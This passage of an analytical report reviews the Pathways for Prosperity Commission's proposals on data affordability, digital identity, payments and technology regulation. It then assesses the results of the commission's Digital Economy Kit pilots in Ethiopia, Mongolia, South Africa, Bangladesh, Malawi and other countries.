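By a common standard, data is affordable if one gigabyte costs no more than 2% of average monthly income. Only 24 of 61 countries met this standard in 2018. Even in a country that meets it, a person earning a fifth of the average could have to spend up to 10% of their income on a gigabyte.

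Operators normally set prices to recover the cost of their networks. Many also charge all customers slightly more to cover losses in rural areas, but this doesn't help poor people in cities, who face the same prices as everyone else. The commission therefore suggested giving every customer a small free allowance, such as 20 megabytes and five text messages a day, with heavier users covering the cost. If 40 of an operator's 100 customers used only the free allowance, and each cost the operator 50 cents a month, the other 60 would each have to pay about 33 cents more a month.

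A free allowance funded by paying customers works only if those customers stay. A rival with no free allowance could charge them less, so the commission thought governments might have to reward or require such schemes. It mentioned Jio, an Indian operator that had given away data while its parent company covered the losses, but doubted that a competitive market would sustain such offers. It also acknowledged that Tanzania's electricity subsidy had little overall effect and that subsidised electricity customers in Colombia got a less reliable supply.

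The commission preferred this approach to universal service funds, which tax operators to pay for connections. In one country, such a fund had paid for 103 towers, but 77 were out of action because nobody had funded their upkeep.

Governments can also influence operators through spectrum licences, which give a company the right to use certain radio frequencies. Some had used auctions mainly to raise money and set the price too high. Mozambique's 2011 auction, for example, attracted no bidders. The commission recommended charging lower fees in poorly served areas and requiring operators to cover a minimum area, as in Sweden. It also wanted governments to let small community networks use frequencies that large operators leave idle. One such network serves isolated mountain communities in Tusheti, Georgia.

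These licence proposals fit the commission's diagnosis less well than the free allowance does. A duty to extend coverage would help the 700 million people without a signal, but not the 1.8 billion who had one and stayed offline. The commission listed affordability as a possible aim of an auction, but almost all its examples were about coverage.

Cheaper data would not be enough to get many women online. In parts of rural India, women avoided public Wi-Fi hotspots because their communities considered such places unsafe or improper. In South Africa, organisers consulted rural women and obtained the village chief's approval before installing computer kiosks, and women's computer use rose. The commission recommended more venues designed this way, along with campaigns to change community norms.

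As evidence for the campaigns, it cited an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where many young men privately supported women working outside the home but wrongly thought their neighbours did not. After researchers corrected this belief, the men's wives were more likely to look for work and find it. The experiment was about jobs, so its relevance to phones is an assumption. It also depended on hidden support for change, so a campaign would have less to reveal where most men do object.

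### Identification, payments and cash transfers

The commission called digital identification and digital payments essential because other services depend on them. An online shop needs a way to take payments, and a lender needs to know who is borrowing. If every firm has to build these systems itself, only large firms can afford to start, but small firms can concentrate on their own ideas if the country provides shared systems that other software can connect to. For the same reason, the commission wanted *interoperability*, meaning that separate systems work together. For example, a customer of one mobile-money company should be able to pay a customer of another.

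In sub-Saharan Africa, 58% of children under five had no birth registration, and worldwide about 1.7 billion people had neither a bank account nor mobile money.

The commission's advice on start-ups is also based on fixed costs. Vetting a small local business costs an investor as much as vetting one with global ambitions. If vetting costs $20,000, it adds 20% to a $100,000 investment but only 0.2% to one of $10 million. The commission wanted donors to pay for shared vetting services and to take the first losses in investment funds.

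An identity system can also exclude people. India's Aadhaar, which identifies people by fingerprints and other physical traits, was at first compulsory. Some public services were available only through it, so anyone it failed to enrol could lose them. In *Positive Disruption*, the commission had praised Aadhaar for sending a message of inclusion, though it warned in an endnote about making digital identification the only route to a service. Six months later, in *The Digital Roadmap*, the commission wrote that the system had required too much of citizens and that India's Supreme Court had limited its scope. It advised governments to judge identity systems by how well they include the most vulnerable, and to keep offline services open.

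The commission also worried about the abuse of data. Officials or companies can use personal records for surveillance, and people who expect this may censor themselves. Encrypting a patient's identity number may not be enough, because when and where they collect tuberculosis drugs can reveal who they are. The commission wanted people to know how others use their data, have some say over it and have a remedy for harm. But it admitted in *Positive Disruption* that its plans for health and education required an unprecedented centralisation of personal data, and that several rich countries had rejected similar ideas. Its safeguards were much less developed than its plans for using the data.

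Digital payments are also central to its case for cash transfers. Only 17% of people in low-income countries had any social assistance, and delivering cash through layers of officials was expensive and open to theft. When Brazil moved its Bolsa Família family grants to electronic cards, administrative costs fell from almost 15% of the value of the grants to less than 3%. At those rates, a budget that had supported 100 families could support about 112.

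That saving is useful, but it would not pay for a new programme in a country without one. The commission recognised that funding was the harder question, and mentioned higher taxes, a levy on successful industries or cuts elsewhere as options. Its findings also imply that a scheme that pays only by phone would miss many of the people most in need of a transfer, because they are among the least likely to have a phone.

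### Rules for unfamiliar technology

The commission thought ordinary lawmaking was too slow for digital technology. It proposed rules that expire on a fixed date or apply only in one area, so that officials could learn from the results. For instance, a government might allow delivery drones in one district for two years and then decide whether to renew the rule. A related method is the *regulatory sandbox*, in which firms test a product on a small scale before the full rules apply. Britain had used sandboxes for financial technology, and Malawi had a similar arrangement for drones.

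It also recommended stricter rules for larger and riskier firms, as in international banking. A new company with a few hundred customers would face lighter requirements than one that handles most of a country's payments. This protects the public where a firm's failure would do the most harm, and it keeps compliance costs from giving large firms an advantage.

Both proposals need regulators who can measure what a temporary rule achieved before it expires and track which firms have become large enough for stricter treatment. The commission described many governments as short of money and skills. Its partial solution was automated reporting, which the National Bank of Rwanda already used to collect data from the banks it supervised.

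The commission argued that citizens should be able to challenge decisions made by algorithms, just as they can appeal against human decisions. It thought errors were more likely in poorer countries, where data are often worse and discrimination more pronounced. It asked firms to audit and retrain their systems regularly. But it did not specify who would hear an appeal or what a company would have to disclose, and none of the 26 recommendations mentions appeals.

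The commission's advice on international rules began with the weak bargaining position of small countries. Large technology companies earn so little in most of these countries that they might leave rather than obey an unusual law, and global bodies give rich countries more influence. The commission therefore recommended that groups of neighbouring or like-minded countries set joint standards, beginning with cybersecurity and data protection. A company would then have more to lose by leaving, and local firms could sell across the group under one set of rules. The group's leverage would depend on its size, since ten markets that each bring in negligible revenue may still not matter much to a global company.

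The commission identified technology governance as the largest knowledge gap it had found in two years and wrote that it had "only scratched the surface". It also criticised countries for copying American, European or Chinese rules without checking whether they suited local conditions.

### The manifesto and the response

The *Digital Manifesto* set out ten steps for governments, including agreeing a digital compact, protecting citizens' data, providing a safety net and writing technology laws that suit their own country. It had a separate section on women's exclusion. But it left out most of the detail that made the longer report useful, including free data allowances, spectrum licence conditions and rules with expiry dates, so a minister who read only the manifesto would have little idea how to achieve what the commission wanted.

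The commission's own staff wrote much of the published comment on the 2019 documents, including Stuart's article and the secretariat's closing note. The East African's account of the manifesto's launch was independent, but it was a news report that didn't assess the proposals. The praise quoted in the secretariat's note is evidence that some officials valued the work, but it isn't an independent review of the recommendations.

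## The planning kit tried in Ethiopia, Mongolia, South Africa and other countries

Most of the recommendations in *The Digital Roadmap* would work only if several ministries and many companies acted together. The commission therefore proposed a digital compact, a shared national plan that government, business and civil society commit to. It also wrote the Digital Economy Kit, a guide to producing a compact, and tried it in three countries in 2019. Several governments adopted the resulting documents, but by 2022 much less had changed in practice.

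### The digital compact

Some groups lose out when new technology is introduced. For example, an online marketplace with automated logistics can take business from existing traders and freight companies, which may then resist reform. The Pathways for Prosperity Commission thought such groups would be more likely to accept a plan if they had helped to shape it and saw their interests reflected in it. A compact could be a set of general goals or a detailed package of binding commitments.

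Firms would fund apprenticeships, accept more competition and meet minimum standards of service. In return they would get a say in the plan, better-trained workers and richer customers. The government would commit money and political effort that could outlast an election, and would gain a mandate and some assurance that others would do their share. The commission gave civil society groups a voice and expected them to lead some of the work, but said much less about them. It wanted donors to fund the compact's priorities instead of their own projects.

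Each firm does best if the others pay for training. Suppose it costs $1,000 to train an apprentice, who then adds $1,500 to the profits of whichever firm employs them. If half of all apprentices leave for a rival, a firm can expect to get back only $750, a loss of $250 per apprentice. So no firm trains anyone, even though every firm would make more money if they all did.

The commission hoped that industry leaders who had helped write a compact would keep to it and champion it. In this example, that works only if a firm would lose more than $250 per apprentice in reputation or goodwill by breaking its promise. The commission proposed no specific penalty. Firms are therefore more likely to keep to a compact in an industry with a strong association that notices who hasn't contributed.

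Within government, the commission wanted a senior cabinet minister or a group of ministers in charge, as in Mexico and Peru. An agency for information and communications technology (ICT) can't tell the education ministry to change the curriculum or the finance ministry to pay for it. Ndulu, Stuart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Driving Digital Transformation*, their book about the kit, that ministries also protect their own authority and have little reason to carry out a plan that their own budget doesn't cover.

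### The three steps of the kit

In *The Digital Economy Kit* (2020), the Pathways for Prosperity Commission divided the work into three steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Existing statistics, comparisons with similar countries, expert interviews | A full report on the country's readiness and short briefing notes |
| Dialogue | The assessment, and leaders from government, business and civil society | A shortlist of priorities, the risks they create and promises of support |
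| Strategy | The findings of the assessment and dialogue | A "strategy primer" with a vision, objectives, actions, someone responsible for each action, and a first look at costs and risks |

The assessment covers four subjects, or "pillars": infrastructure, people, finance, and policy and regulation. Infrastructure includes digital identification and payments as well as electricity and networks. For electricity, a team would find out what share of households, firms and public offices had a reliable supply, and then how this differed between regions or social groups. The commission discouraged teams from dropping a pillar early, because some participants would want to use the process to fund projects they already had in mind.

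A local consultancy or research institute usually ran the process, while the commission's staff at Oxford advised. It took six to nine months and cost a few hundred thousand dollars at most, plus the time of about six people at Oxford. The staff called the final document a primer because they thought only a government should write its national strategy. The kit ended with the primer, leaving laws, budgets and investment to each country.

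### The 2019 pilots

The three pilots had different goals and ways of consulting people.

| Country | Goal | Who ran it | Consultation | Where the draft went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Jobs | Genesis Analytics, an economics consultancy, with the Gordon Institute of Business Science | Five workshops | The president's Public-Private Growth Initiative and the presidential commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
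| Mongolia | Less dependence on mining | Access Solutions, a policy consultancy, with the Cabinet Secretariat and two other agencies | Five workshops and a national conference | Cabinet Secretariat, as a basis for new laws and investment projects |
| Ethiopia | Jobs and foreign exchange | Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, with the Ministry of Innovation and Technology | Individual meetings and three workshops | Council of Ministers, the Ethiopian cabinet |

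The South African team began with industries that might create jobs, then looked at the obstacles. Three workshops covered services for foreign clients, online platforms for low-skilled workers and the country's prospects as a regional technology hub. Two more covered internet access and skills. An advisory board brought in chief executives and senior officials who would probably not have attended a workshop.

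In Mongolia, a representative of a poor district told phone company executives and officials how patchy the district's service was. They had not known this, according to Phillips, Qhotsokoane and colleagues (2021) in *Lessons from implementing the Digital Economy Kit*, because official statistics had hidden the problem. A representative of a yurt district also reported that 80% of semi-nomadic people's requests for community support were for loans to buy internet devices.

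The Ethiopian team started with private meetings because earlier national dialogues had produced mixed results. The kit reports about 30 meetings, while the commission's *Completed Kits* reports about 50. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed's government, which took office in 2018, wanted quick results and not just another long-term plan.

### Ethiopia: from cabinet approval to payments policy

The pilot led directly to Ethiopia's first national digital strategy, *Digital Ethiopia 2025*, which also drew on work by Dalberg, a consultancy advising the innovation ministry. The cabinet approved the strategy, and the government published it in June 2020 with a foreword by Abiy.

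Phillips and colleagues wrote that the strategy took less than six months from first discussion to approval. This seems inconsistent with the later book's timeline, in which the process alone lasts from July 2019 to February 2020.

Even with the prime minister's backing, the strategy risked stalling in the innovation ministry, which had little power over other ministries. Eight months after publication, the Tony Blair Institute and the official leading the work, Myriam Said, held a meeting to revive interest. The government then divided the strategy into four parts and assigned responsibility for each. The central bank took payments and the trade ministry took online commerce. By then Said had moved to the prime minister's office, where it was easier to press other ministries.

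Ndulu and colleagues trace the central bank's digital payments plan for 2021–2024 and its rules for licensing payment providers to the strategy. But the licensing rules date from April 2020, two months before the strategy came out. The pilot may still have influenced them, since its consultations and drafting had finished by February. The central bank had wanted rules that would in effect have banned mobile money, until the finance ministry intervened.

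The strategy's role in opening up telecoms is less clear. The government had announced the partial privatisation of the state operator, Ethio telecom, in June 2018, a year before the pilot began. Said believed the strategy sped up the process by explaining to new companies why they should compete, but Said, who had led the strategy, was not a neutral judge.

### Mongolia: 181 services and a new ministry

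The clearest change was in Mongolia, where the government launched e-Mongolia in October 2020, about a year after the primer was published. The platform offered 181 public services online, and people could also get documents from machines resembling cash dispensers. This mattered partly because some local officials had taken bribes to issue licences and other papers, or to issue them faster.

Oyun-Erdene Luvsannamsrai, the cabinet secretary during the pilot, became prime minister of Mongolia in January 2021 and warned that ministries slow to put their services online would face anti-corruption inspections. The head of the pilot team, Bolor-Erdene Battsengel, had meanwhile taken charge of the government's communications and IT agency, which oversaw the platform. Battsengel later became state secretary of a new digital ministry.

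The primer had proposed e-Mongolia, and people from the pilot carried it out, so the commission can claim some credit. But the government had been connecting its ministries' databases since 2016, and nobody could have planned for the cabinet secretary's promotion. The platform by itself also did little to make the economy less dependent on coal and copper, which was the pilot's main goal. Ndulu and colleagues describe the online services and new ministry that followed, but not the laws that the Cabinet Secretariat had planned to draft. Battsengel resigned shortly before the book went to press, blaming organised misinformation and cyberbullying.

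### South Africa: a plan for 500,000 outsourcing jobs

In South Africa, the first attempt to turn the primer into policy failed. Genesis had contributed to a national plan for the digital economy, but the plan collapsed when the minister in charge lost the post. A separate plan, for business process outsourcing, won the public backing of the trade minister, Ebrahim Patel, who had been sceptical about digital technology. Genesis had worked on it alongside the pilot with the industry's association, the trade ministry and Harambee, a social enterprise that trains young people.

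The partners aimed to create 100,000 jobs by 2023 and 500,000 by 2030, with one in five going to excluded young people. By Ndulu and colleagues' own figures, the 2030 target was ten times the earlier one of 50,000 new jobs, though they describe it as double the previous ambition. The industry employed about 255,000 people when they wrote, so adding 500,000 jobs would nearly triple its workforce.

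The book appeared too early to show whether the industry met its 2023 target. The industry had grown significantly, but it was already growing before the pilot, and the pandemic had pushed more work online. The partners already knew one another. The pilot probably helped them agree on a plan, but that doesn't mean it created the jobs. AI can now handle much routine customer service, as the commission had predicted, which makes the 2030 target look riskier too.

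Two other proposals in the primer, to release more radio spectrum and lower mobile data prices, also made progress. Ndulu and colleagues don't credit the pilot with either. A popular campaign for cheaper data had been running since 2016.

### Bangladesh, Malawi and other countries

The team in Bangladesh worked with the BRAC Institute of Governance and Development, a local research institute. A former cabinet secretary attended most of the meetings and persuaded reluctant officials to take part. Thirteen of the primer's 23 recommendations concerned private business. A year after publication, more public services were online, and the government had introduced a digital identity for small online firms. There was little progress in building an industry that could sell services abroad.

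The local team attributed this largely to weak leadership among private firms. Bangladesh's clothing makers have a powerful association that has won them subsidies and trade finance, but the country's outsourcing firms had nothing comparable. South Africa's outsourcing firms did have such an association, and they kept working on their part of the plan when the government's attention moved elsewhere. The contrast between the two countries is limited evidence that a digital compact needs organised firms as well as a willing government.

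In Malawi, the National Planning Commission sponsored the work. By January 2021, the steering committee had lost both its leaders, the cabinet secretary and the central bank governor. Phillips and colleagues wrote that month, too optimistically, that broad support had protected the strategy from changes of personnel after the country's election. A year after publication, the strategy was still waiting for a cabinet committee's approval, and the planning commission and the digital ministry disagreed over which should present it.

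Some of the digital strategy's wording reached Malawi's ten-year national plan. The planners copied two commitments on digital skills in full, including one to change teacher training. The strategy also proposed phasing out a 10% tax on data and text packages, but the national plan committed the government only to "review the tax regimes" for the sector, which it could do without making data any cheaper.

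In Benin, the presidency and the digital ministry led the project together, and the team compared the country with a few others to clarify its needs. Lesotho's cabinet approved a strategy in June 2022, too late for Ndulu and colleagues to judge its results.

They also describe a country they do not name, where the president's digital adviser supported the kit but the minister for digital policy did not. The president asked both to lead the steering committee, but the minister withdrew. The ministry largely ignored the primer and updated its own strategy instead. The Oxford staff had not known about the rivalry, partly because they relied on a foreign donor for advice. Support from the president's office was evidently not enough without the ministry that would have to do much of the work.

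### The lessons the team drew

In January 2021, Phillips and colleagues published seven lessons, most of them about local ownership and broad participation. Their warning about middle managers is probably the most useful to other governments. In one country, a ministry outside the digital field supported its part of the strategy but needed more than a year to understand and plan the changes. In another, ministries were unprepared for their new duties and dropped several parts of the strategy. South Africa invited division heads to some workshops, which helped them understand the plan before they had to act on it.

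They also found that local teams tended to consult ministers and chief executives first and poorer people last, so the Oxford staff had to press the teams to include poorer people. That pressure was in some tension with the principle of letting each country set its own priorities.

In their more critical 2023 book, Ndulu and colleagues call the lack of attention to implementation a design error. The Oxford staff had assumed that a good process would leave behind a group determined to carry out the plan, but they had no way to check whether such a group existed or what further help it needed. The book advises others to study a country's politics first, and to start only where the government wants the process, a senior official will champion it and the timing suits the political calendar. In Malawi, senior officials had wanted the kit, but Ndulu and colleagues think that bureaucratic politics,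 special interests and the elite's weak commitment to development made success unlikely in the short term.

Their candour makes the book more believable, but the book is not an independent evaluation. Three of its four authors worked on the kit, and most of the 32 interviews were with people who took part. Nobody had decided in advance how to measure success. The authors therefore claim only that the kit contributed to changes, not that it caused them. This claim fits the evidence and is more cautious than the "significant impact" that Phillips and colleagues reported two years earlier.

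### The World Bank's assessments

Several organisations offered something similar to the kit, including the United Nations Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, which assesses countries' technology needs. The closest equivalent was the World Bank's digital economy assessment. In three of the seven countries in the book, the World Bank was already working on an assessment or began one soon after work with the kit started.

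| | Digital Economy Kit | World Bank assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | The country's own planning | Choosing what the World Bank will finance |
| Usual length | Six to nine months | Three to six months |
| Framework | Four pillars, with inclusion considered in each | Five foundations, including infrastructure, skills and financial services |
| Consultation | A required step | Meetings and workshops in some countries |

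Governments also gave practical reasons for using the kit. Anir Chowdhury, who leads Bangladesh's digital programme, liked its short list of feasible actions. The country's 2016 ICT policy had listed 343 actions without ranking them by priority. Most earlier studies of Ethiopia had concentrated on networks and internet access, so Said valued the kit's attention to the whole economy.

Ndulu and colleagues also cite the World Bank's own evaluators, who found that the Bank's assessments did not deal adequately with poverty and inclusion. The kit's advantage on these issues depended partly on pressure from Oxford. Mark Schoeman of Genesis thought the primers would have been weaker on inclusion without that pressure.

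The World Bank can lend money to carry out its recommendations, which the kit's team could not do. The two worked well together in Lesotho. A member of the Bank's Lesotho team reported that the kit had helped the government explain what it wanted, and the Bank's new lending programme put more emphasis on digital skills among public officials as a result.

### Digital Pathways at Oxford

From January 2020 until March 2022, the commission's successor, Digital Pathways at Oxford, studied how poorer countries can govern digital technology, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Digital Pathways at Oxford*. It also supported the later kits and helped countries plan what to do after them. In South Africa it funded work with mobile operators and the government on new ways to price data, and in Ethiopia it commissioned advice on a fund for start-ups.

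The Gates Foundation paid for the three pilots as part of the commission. Money for later kits came from Britain's foreign ministry, a United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic investment group) and another government donor. Ndulu, the kit's main architect, died in February 2021. By the time the book appeared, the Oxford staff had stopped running kits and left the method free for others to use.

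The school returned to the subject with the Oxford Digital Public Infrastructure Research Lab, announced in November 2024 in the Oxford Martin School's *Digital infrastructure examined in low- and middle-income nations*. Digital public infrastructure means shared systems such as payment platforms and data exchanges, much like the foundational digital systems in *The Digital Roadmap*. Co-Develop funds the lab and Dercon co-directs it. Co-Develop's *Oxford Dives into Studying Digital Public Infrastructure* describes it as an extension of the commission's and Digital Pathways' work. The lab is starting in Ethiopia, where researchers plan to study how such infrastructure affects areas such as access to finance, social protection and the integration of refugees. Their research could provide the kind of evidence about people's lives that nobody planned to collect for the kit.
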